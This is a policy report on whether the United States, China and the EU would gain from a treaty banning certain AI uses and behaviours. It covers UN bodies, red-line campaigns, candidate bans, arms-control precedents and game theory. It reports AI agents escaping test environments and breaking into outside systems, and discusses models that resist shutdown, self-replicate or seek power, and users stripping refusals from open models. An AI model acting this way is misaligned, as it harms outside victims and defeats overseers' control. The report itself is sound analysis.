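# National interests in negotiating a global treaty to prohibit certain uses of AI: the United States, China and the European Union

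## What an AI prohibitions treaty would be, and what exists today

An AI prohibitions treaty would be a legally binding agreement between states that forbids certain uses of artificial intelligence, certain behaviours of AI systems, or the development of certain systems. No global treaty of this kind is in force, and as of early December 2026, governments have not opened negotiations on a general one. Separate UN talks in Geneva deal with weapons.

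National leaders now pay far more attention to AI. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But most of the things a worried government can ask for are not bans. It can ask for shared safety tests, for example, or cheaper access to computing power.

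### The vocabulary

A prohibition forbids something outright, such as letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon, whereas regulation permits something on conditions, such as letting companies release a model only after testing it for dangerous abilities. Campaigners call prohibitions "red lines". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines them as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain AI behaviours and uses".

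In practice, prohibition and regulation overlap. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU undertook to identify risk thresholds that the most advanced systems must not cross without effective mitigation. The OECD site's post lists this among existing multilateral red lines, but the Seoul text is regulation rather than prohibition because it allows systems to cross the thresholds if mitigation is effective. The post also calls for developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a red line, so a ban on a behaviour would probably require a good deal of compulsory testing.

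A treaty also differs from a political declaration in that it creates legal duties for the states that join it. A declaration records what governments intend, and a government can change its mind without breaking any law. UN General Assembly resolutions are much closer to declarations than to treaties, since the Assembly can only make recommendations on matters like this.

States join a treaty in steps, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapon, is a convenient example of them:

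- **Signature** shows that a state accepts the text and means to join. It does not normally bind the state to the treaty's rules, though the state should do nothing to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Israel signed the Convention in 1993 and has not gone further.
- **Ratification** is the later act by which a state consents to be bound, usually after approval at home. In the United States two thirds of the senators present must agree first.
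- A **reservation** is a statement by which a joining state excludes or alters a provision as it applies to itself. Negotiators can rule reservations out, and the Convention's drafters did so for all of its main articles.
- **Entry into force** is the moment when the duties begin. The Convention's drafters set it at 180 days after the 65th ratification, and it came in April 1997. Even then a treaty binds only the states that have ratified it.
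- **Withdrawal** is a state's departure under the treaty's own terms, generally after a period of notice. The Convention requires 90 days, and the departing state must explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

These clauses can matter as much as the prohibition itself. A ban with a broad reservation for intelligence agencies constrains states much less than it appears to, as does one that a state can leave at three months' notice with its data centres intact.

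The proposals often refer to **frontier AI**, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these models keep changing, a treaty would have to define them by something inspectors can measure, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities or the amount of compute used to build a model. **Compute** is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, and it comes from specialised chips. Very few countries have much of it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. A ban on building some kind of frontier system would therefore mainly restrict these two states, and if either stayed out, signatures from the other 190 or so would not make up for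 its absence.

An **autonomous weapon** is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that finds and hits a tank by itself after someone launches it towards a stretch of front. A drone that a pilot steers onto the tank is not an autonomous weapon.

### The two UN bodies

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI governance, and neither can prohibit anything. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual report, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers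 and campaigners once a year for at most two days. Both mandates cover only non-military AI, so they exclude autonomous weapons.

UN records show that the General Assembly adopted the resolution creating these bodies without a vote. Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus, and Iraq's, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, urged every delegation to support the outcome, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

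The General Assembly split on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts to the Panel. There were 117 votes in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

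The 117 to 2 vote is good evidence that Washington objects to the UN as a place for AI governance. It is weak evidence that the 117 governments in favor want bans, because voting for a list of scientists does not commit a government to any limit on what it may build. Some 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote, and Ukraine, which supported the Panel, abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

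Six months of consultations before the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for poorer countries to build and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. Anyone who hopes to win support for a prohibition from the whole UN membership has to take governments' priorities into account.

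### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known demand for a treaty, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), came a month after the Assembly created the two bodies. The journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the General Assembly in New York on 22 September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign and organised the launch with the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, and the campaign now counts over 300, along with more than 90 organisations.

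The signatories come from countries whose governments disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Chinese signatories include the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI company Z.ai. No government signed, and the 11 heads of state and ministers whom the campaign advertises no longer hold those posts.

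The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but did not specify what the lines should be. The organisers offer examples, including AI control of nuclear launches and systems that copy themselves without human authorisation, but they leave the choice to scientists and diplomats, according to the campaign's site. Leaving the choice open surely helped to gather signatures. The signatures therefore show agreement that some prohibitions should exist, but not on any particular one.

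The organisers' deadline of the end of 2026 was also only for starting a treaty process. In their plan of next steps, they described two acceptable results: a General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that launched negotiations on a binding treaty. The prohibitions, verification and independent oversight body would have come later.

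Even these steps look out of reach. The organisers hoped that the UN Panel would publish a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable. Bengio and Ressa, who both signed the Call, became the Panel's co-chairs, but when they presented its first report in July 2026 they declined to recommend any policy, saying that doing so would politicise the evidence. Tanner and colleagues list the topics of the coming briefs as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The organisers also wanted the July Dialogue to produce an outcome document defining red lines, but the Assembly's resolution provides only for a summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs. It leaves any attempt to agree "common understandings" among governments to the second session, in New York in 2027.

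The campaign reports six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. It overstates its political support since the launch by including Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch, and US Vice President JD Vance, whose government voted against appointing a panel of scientists, a smaller step than a treaty.

On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. The signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, and they ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross a threshold. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the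 United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. They proposed no prohibition, but an institution of that kind could one day police one, which makes the call the nearest thing to progress on the campaign's agenda.

Three days later, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA, The Future Society and other groups welcomed the leaders' text. They want governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself, until developers can do it safely. They cited the deadline and asked governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now", so the talks had still not begun with three months left.

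On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, for the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The signatories did not agree on any shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

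On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, a deadline almost a year later than the campaign's. He called for "AI risk management" and did not mention red lines. The AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), describes international regulation as little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres went further on weapons the next day, telling the Security Council that states should urgently start negotiating a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

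### The agreements and forums that exist

| Agreement or forum | Date | Members | Legal force | Does it ban anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | 193 states | Recommendation | Urges states to prohibit social scoring and mass surveillance |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | 2023 | G7 | Voluntary | Asks developers not to build systems that, for example, facilitate terrorism |
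| Seoul ministerial statement | 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Political declaration | No; promises risk thresholds |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | EU member states | Binding law within the EU | Yes, a list of uses |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | States in and beyond Europe | Binding on states that ratify | No list of banned uses |
| US-China understanding on nuclear weapons | 2024 | United States, China | Political declaration | In substance, yes: humans keep the decision to use them |
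| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 2025 | All 193 UN members | Advice and discussion | No |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026, led by the United States | Non-binding | No; concerns supply chains |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 signatories, led by China | Agreement to found an organisation | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Political declaration | No |
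| Paris Call | November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies | Political declaration | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Continuing | Parties to a convention on conventional weapons | No agreed instrument yet | Not yet |

A global treaty of prohibitions would have to be worldwide, legally binding and an actual ban, and nothing in the table meets all three conditions. Of the texts that mention bans, the UNESCO recommendation has the widest membership. The bans it mentions cover mass surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their conduct), but it is not legally binding, and several of the states that adopted it run large surveillance systems. The nuclear understanding includes the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, but it covers a single point and has no legal force. The EU's bans are legally binding but apply only within the EU's market.

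States are also splitting into camps as they join the newest organisations. In June 2026 the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. A month later 29 countries signed China's agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. Some worried that the two projects would deepen a division of AI governance between an American bloc and a Chinese one. The experts also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific issue.

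## Choosing what to ban

A treaty has to name what it forbids, a choice the organisers of the Global Call could leave to others. The lists of candidates already overlap a good deal. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors in London and identified seven areas, without full consensus on any specific line, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. The areas included loss of control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of children and adults, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's site, has a shorter list: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion, and systems that their operators cannot control.

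Governments that agree about a danger may still disagree about what to ban. Two might both fear a pathogen designed with AI, for example, but disagree about whether to forbid designing it, the model that can help, or the training run that produced the model.

### Uses, behaviours and development

A ban on a **use** restricts the people who operate a system. The system may be able to watch every street in a city or order a nuclear launch, but nobody is allowed to use it that way.

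A ban on a **behaviour** restricts the design of the system. For example, developers must build it so that it never resists being shut down or copies itself to other machines without permission, whatever its users ask. The OECD site's post, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, uses impersonation to illustrate the difference between a use ban and a behaviour ban. A use ban would forbid a fraudster from using an AI to mimic somebody's voice, while a behaviour ban would require that the AI never pass itself off as human.

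A ban on **development** stops anyone from building the system, usually by capping its capabilities or its training compute. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in Washington on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans in most or all fields (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Campaigners have also drafted a treaty with the same aim.

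A government would have to enforce many use bans against itself, since armies and police forces are the most likely to want AI for targeting or surveillance. Bans on behaviour and development would mostly restrict a small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

### Four tests

Negotiators can put the same questions to any candidate. Can they define it well enough that the parties would agree, in a particular case, whether someone had crossed the line? Could other states see a breach? Which state would give up something that it already has or wants? And would the ban still do any good if one major power stayed out? For the main candidates the answers come out roughly like this:

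| Candidate | Kind | Can negotiators define it? | Can others see a breach? | Who gives something up? | Does it help if a major power stays out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Use | Yes, if they limit it to the decision | Hardly | Almost nobody | Yes |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | Partly | Sometimes | States that run such systems | Yes, for people in the states that join |
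| Autonomous weapons | Use | They dispute it | Sometimes, from wreckage | States that build them | Little |
| AI help with biological weapons | Use or behaviour | Mostly, though vaccine research lies close by | In public models, by testing | Mainly developers of open models | Somewhat |
| Self-replication without approval | Behaviour | Fairly well | Usually after the event | Nobody on purpose, but proof is costly | Somewhat |
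| Resisting shutdown, seeking power | Behaviour | Poorly | Mainly in tests | Nobody on purpose, but proof is costly | Somewhat |
| Recursive self-improvement | Behaviour or development | Poorly | Hardly | The United States, then China | No |
| Training above a compute limit | Development | Yes, with a number | Fairly well, at large sites | The United States, then China | No |

The OECD site's post recommends defining a prohibited behaviour by marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. This should work for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions and outcomes, but it works much less well for power-seeking. The post tries to define power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, and under that wording a model that installs useful software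 for its user might be in breach.

Recursive self-improvement is even harder to ban, because it has no obvious starting point. Participants in London discussed an outright ban on systems that update themselves in real time, but noted that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit would look arbitrary. By September 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

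One option is to cap the compute used to train a model. The GCSP piece suggests an international reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs (the number of arithmetical operations used in training) and reports that South Korean law and a Chinese standards framework both use markers near the lower figure. These markers single out models for closer scrutiny but do not forbid anything. They also become outdated quickly as algorithms improve. If a developer can reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁵ and falls under the cap, though it is equally dangerous. A treaty would need a way to lower the cap without a new round of ratifications.

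Several incidents in the summer of 2026 show how a breach of a ban might come to light. Reuters reported in *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) that AI agents from OpenAI had escaped their testing environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, noted that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. In each case the public account came from the victim or the developer. This is somewhat reassuring, but a breach that harmed no outsider could easily stay hidden inside a company or an army with reasons to keep quiet.

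How much governments would give up by banning an AI behaviour depends mostly on the standard of proof. No government wants a model that resists shutdown, but a ban on that behaviour would come with the requirement, proposed in the post on the OECD's site, that developers prove in advance that their models comply. According to the post, they "probably" cannot do so for many current language models. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough, and determined users keep finding ways round their safeguards. A strict standard would keep today's leading models off the market, while a loose one would reduce the ban to a promise to try. Negotiators could therefore agree quickly on which behaviour to ban and still spend years on the standard.

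Development bans lose the most effectiveness when a major power stays out. If the United States stopped training above a certain level and China did not, the United States would lose its lead and the dangerous system would still exist. The London participants therefore treated coordination between the two countries as a prerequisite for any universal red line on escalating capabilities or loss of control. A ban on surveillance depends much less on every major power joining, because it benefits people in the states that join whatever happens elsewhere.

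### Human control over nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese government's account agreed on this point. The two leaders also made a vaguer statement that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

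The commitment covers one decision and leaves out the software that detects an incoming attack, estimates how many missiles are coming, ranks the possible responses or carries the order to the crews. An AI system could do all of that, and a president with a few minutes to choose could approve its recommendation, without breaking the commitment. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly indicated that American missiles were coming, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A rule that requires a human only at the final step offers limited protection if that person has no independent way to check the system.

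The leaders also did not define human control, arrange any way to check it or schedule further talks. They signed no agreement, and Biden left office two months later.

The Lima commitment required little new from the United States, which had joined Britain and France in 2022 in a broader promise to keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision on nuclear use. China had made no comparable promise in public, so its commitment was new, though there is no sign that it had planned to hand the decision to a machine. Russia took no part. Even its Perimeter system, inherited from the Soviet Union, reportedly keeps people involved by letting officers in a bunker launch a retaliation if the leadership has gone silent after a nuclear attack.

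The statement could remain useful even if some powers do not join. A state that automates its launch decision endangers itself because the system could make an error, so other states have good reason not to automate theirs even if a rival does. But outsiders cannot inspect a rival's command software, and they would probably not discover cheating until it was too late to matter.

The UN General Assembly took up a wider version late in 2025, in a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Roughly 115 states voted in favour, fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia, and more than 40 abstained. Two months earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had told the Security Council that nuclear decisions must always remain with humans, according to SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN*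 (2025). The United States had already agreed on that narrow point.

The difference in scope may explain the American vote. A resolution on command, control and communications covers warning and planning systems, where armed forces expect AI to be useful. The nuclear powers also tend to resist rules on their arsenals from states without nuclear weapons. The vote does not show which motive applied, but either would be a problem for a negotiator who wanted to use the Assembly to turn the Lima sentence into a treaty article.

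### AI help with biological weapons

France convened the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Stanciuc, citing the monitoring group Security Council Report, describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Earlier formal meetings had dealt with AI and international security more generally. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) traces them back to a British initiative in July 2023.

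This time the Council heard from the companies. Amodei told it that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of losing control of the future (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Yoshua Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

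Amodei proposed an order of steps, which Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sets out:

1. Governments make small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
2. They build systems to verify one another's commitments.
3. They set up a global alert system.

The governments' replies dealt far more with how to govern AI than with biology. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards and promised to make AI central to the G20's discussions in 2027. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that China called for shared global governance. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House, said that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a "new global governance structure". Pakistan's foreign minister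 warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

Amodei presumably picked biological weapons because almost every country has already renounced them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans their development, production and stockpiling, and has 189 parties according to The Washington Times (2025). The ban applies whatever the method, so a state that uses AI to design a pathogen as a weapon already breaks it. Parties must also prevent anyone on their territory from making such weapons. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw such work by terrorists and other private groups, and to give them no support.

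A new ban on the *use* of AI for this purpose would therefore add next to nothing in law. Existing law requires governments to prevent biological weapons, but it has no specific rules on what a model may answer. This leaves a gap when a company releases a general-purpose model with no hostile intent and a stranger uses it to get past a difficult step. A *behaviour* ban would fill the gap by requiring developers to build models that refuse such requests. Borenstein and Peltz describe Amodei's request as an agreement on not letting AI build biological weapons, which could mean either kind of ban, though only a behaviour ban would add much to existing law.

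Several frontier companies have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Anthropic has also reported blocking what may have been real attempts. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed its report before publication, saw in it "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If Weber is right, the law very probably already prohibited their governments from developing such weapons, but as far as anyone knows, it was Anthropic's own filter that stopped them.

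A behaviour ban is reasonably easy to define. The post on the OECD's site suggests that a model must never give an "unauthorised user" detailed, actionable help of the kind that real weapons programmes need. The word "unauthorised" allows exemptions for vaccine researchers, and also for military biodefence laboratories. Testers can check public models by asking them dangerous questions, but they cannot do this with a model that an intelligence service keeps for its own use.

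A strict duty to refuse would burden open-weight models most, and many of the best of those are Chinese. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, and a user with modest skill can often remove its refusals by training it a little further. A company that sells access through its own servers keeps control of the filters. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Council that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to an open Chinese model. He was talking about cybersecurity, but developers of open models could make much the same complaint about any duty to refuse.

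The ban would also be weaker if a large exporter of models stayed out, because a terrorist needs only one capable model without filters. It would still reduce the supply of such models and might allow time for other defences, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

Amodei's verification step has a discouraging history. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add a system of checks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. In September 2025, President Donald Trump seemed to reopen the subject by pledging to lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by pioneering an AI verification system (Fluegel, 2025, Carnegie Endowment). His remarks lacked detail, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*. He was also offering to use AI to catch weapons makers, not to let foreigners examine American AI.

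### The ban on blinding lasers

States have banned a weapon before armies used it widely. In Vienna in October 1995, they adopted a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that forbids laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol came into force in 1998. China joined that year, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009.

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is narrow. It bans use and transfer, but not development, production or stockpiling, and it provides for no inspections. It defines permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight to below 20/200 in both eyes on a standard eye test. It also exempts blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use, including attacks on optical equipment, so armies kept their rangefinders, target designators and dazzlers.

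China and the United States both gave something up under the ban on blinding lasers. In the year of the conference, a Chinese state company was advertising the ZM-87, a laser meant to injure eyes, at arms fairs, and that autumn the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted system. Neither weapon was central to either country's war plans. The ban needed little verification because large-scale use would leave blinded soldiers as evidence. It would have kept some value even if one of the powers had stayed out, because lasers that blind infantry would not decide a war.

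Like the ban on blinding lasers, a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would be narrow and would require states to give up little, but breaches would be harder for others to detect. A ban on training frontier models has little in common with the laser ban. Armies could give up blinding lasers and keep the rest of their laser technology, whereas the capabilities that make a frontier model dangerous are largely the same ones that make it useful.

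### Cheap bans and costly ones

These cases seem to support the cynical view that parties agree most easily to bans that require them to give up the least. There is a lot of truth in that, but a ban that requires nobody to give up anything may also change nothing. For example, no known weapons programme stopped because of what Biden and Xi said in Lima.

But a ban can fail even if it requires states to give up little. The United States had already committed not to let AI decide on a nuclear launch when it voted against the Assembly's resolution, and it had no biological weapons programme to protect when it rejected inspections in 2001. In both cases it objected to the accompanying provisions rather than the ban itself. States can also be willing to sign a ban because it is easy to break. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme on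 an enormous scale.

Bans that required states to give up valuable weapons have also succeeded. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, many of them new, and let each other's inspectors watch. Each accepted the loss because it could verify that the other was destroying its missiles too. The treaty lasted three decades before collapsing in 2019. The rule that bans succeed when states give up little probably holds best where compliance is hard to verify, as it currently is for most of AI.

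Defenders of easy bans reply that they build the procedures and trust that harder ones need. The GCSP piece argues that states almost never start with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and that in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance they began with narrow, practical measures. Limits on nuclear testing also began narrowly. In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect one another's explosions from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. Limits on underground tests followed in the 1970s. It is hard to say whether the first agreement caused the later ones, since the same improvement in relations could have produced them all.

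The Biological Weapons Convention counts against this reply, because it still has no verification system after half a century. The Lima statement also has no procedures that states could expand later. So the reply seems right about easy bans that come with some procedures. A ban on AI help with biological weapons could qualify if it required the parties to agree on a common set of tests, find a way to share results without spreading instructions for making weapons, and name an office to contact when a model failed. They could reuse these arrangements for bans covering self-replication or loss of control.

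Kratsios rejected new global mechanisms. In the same week, however, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a mechanism for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. A bilateral procedure may therefore be open to negotiators even though a global one is not.

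## Working out whether a state gains by accepting a ban

A state can benefit from a ban that requires it to give something up, provided the ban also restricts its rivals. A government therefore has to compare a world in which every state obeys the ban with one in which none does, and then judge whether its rivals would comply. Political scientists studied these questions long before anyone applied them to AI, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons and trade, but their reasoning applies fairly well to AI.

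### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to protect itself can frighten its neighbours into arming as well, and all of them may end up poorer and no safer. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes for its own security reduce the security of others. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that big could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies.

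Jervis compared two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag, which all of them prefer to anything else, and a hunter leaves to chase a rabbit only if he fears that another hunter will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to cheat while the other keeps its word, so greed as well as fear gives it a reason to cheat. Reassurance may be enough to maintain cooperation in a Stag Hunt, but a Prisoner's Dilemma also requires some penalty for cheating.

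The game-theory model that fits a ban depends on whether a state would want the banned AI even if it were sure that nobody else would have it. Hardly any government would then want a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but quite a few might want the world's only superintelligent AI if they thought they could control it.

Leaders can also overlook the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. It favoured building.

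According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Peaceful states then have to behave much like aggressors. Frontier AI clearly has the second problem, since a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner either to repair them or to exploit them. It is much less clear whether AI favours attackers. Trager (2024) argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that a greater advantage for attackers can even lead to better outcomes under some conditions.

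A mistaken belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others could start a race as effectively as a correct one. In 1914 most European leaders expected the side that attacked first to win quickly, and they armed and mobilised accordingly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

Jervis's remedies all change what states expect to gain or lose. States can make mutual restraint more rewarding, reduce the harm to a state whose partner cheats, or reduce what a state can gain by cheating. They can also split one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm and each side can check the other's compliance along the way. This is a good argument for the sequence of small agreements that Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council, but it works only where the subject can be split, and a state that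 secretly builds a dominant AI needs to cheat only once.

### How long cheating can go undetected

Suppose two states agree on a ban. The numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. Each state gets 3 points a year while both keep the ban and 1 point a year if both race. A state that cheats undetected gets 4 points a year, and its victim gets 0. Once the victim finds out, the ban collapses and both race permanently.

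Two more quantities matter. The discount factor, *d*, is the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's. The detection lag, *k*, is the number of years before the victim finds out. An honest state gets 3 every year. A cheat gets 4 for *k* years and 1 in every year after that, which is worth the same as a steady yearly income of 4 − 3*d*^*k*. Honesty therefore pays if

*d*^*k* ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3.

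If *d* is 0.9, the ban holds as long as each side would detect cheating within about ten years. Fearon (1998) derived the same condition for continuous time in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. He found that an agreement is easier to enforce when states care more about the future, detect violations sooner, gain less from cheating and lose more from a breakdown.

The victim can take as long as ten years to detect cheating only if the prize for cheating is small. If the prize rises from 4 to 20, the right-hand side becomes 17/19, or about 0.89, and the victim has to detect cheating within about one year. This is one reason why states could ban blinding lasers without any inspections but could not safely do the same with the most capable AI systems.

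The ban also becomes more fragile when governments discount the future heavily, perhaps because they expect an election or a successor who will abandon the treaty. If *d* falls to 0.7 and the prize stays at 4, the permitted lag drops from ten years to three.

All of this assumes the victim can still retaliate. Fearon points out that this assumption may fail in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal can weaken its opponents permanently. An AI that gave its owner lasting dominance would have the same effect. The cheat would keep receiving 20 after being discovered, so no discount factor would be high enough to make compliance the better choice, and detection would help only if it came before the system was working.

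### Bargaining over which ban

Fearon's main criticism of earlier theorists was that they treated cooperation as a single choice between keeping a deal and breaking it. States first have to agree on which deal to make, and there are nearly always several that they would all prefer to having no deal.

Limits on frontier AI are a good example. A treaty could freeze every country's training at its present level, which would keep the leader ahead, or set one ceiling for everyone at the leader's present level, which would let the others catch up. The leader and the other countries might all prefer either version to an unlimited race and still spend years arguing over which to adopt.

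In Fearon's model, each side holds out for its preferred version of the agreement until one gives way, and both lose by waiting. States that care more about the future find an agreement easier to enforce, but they also hold out longer because they expect to live with its terms for a long time. In one of his examples, with a discount rate of 10% a year, the parties settle within a year about 63% of the time in the slowest equilibrium. At a rate of 5%, which means they care more about the future, the same formula gives about 39%. Fearon admits that the result is less secure when the parties can offer many compromises instead of choosing between two fixed deals.

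The early Cold War fits the model quite well. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power without getting much in return. On Fearon's reading, Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to give way first. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has the same reason to wait. If both governments expect their bargaining position to improve, neither will hurry to accept a ban.

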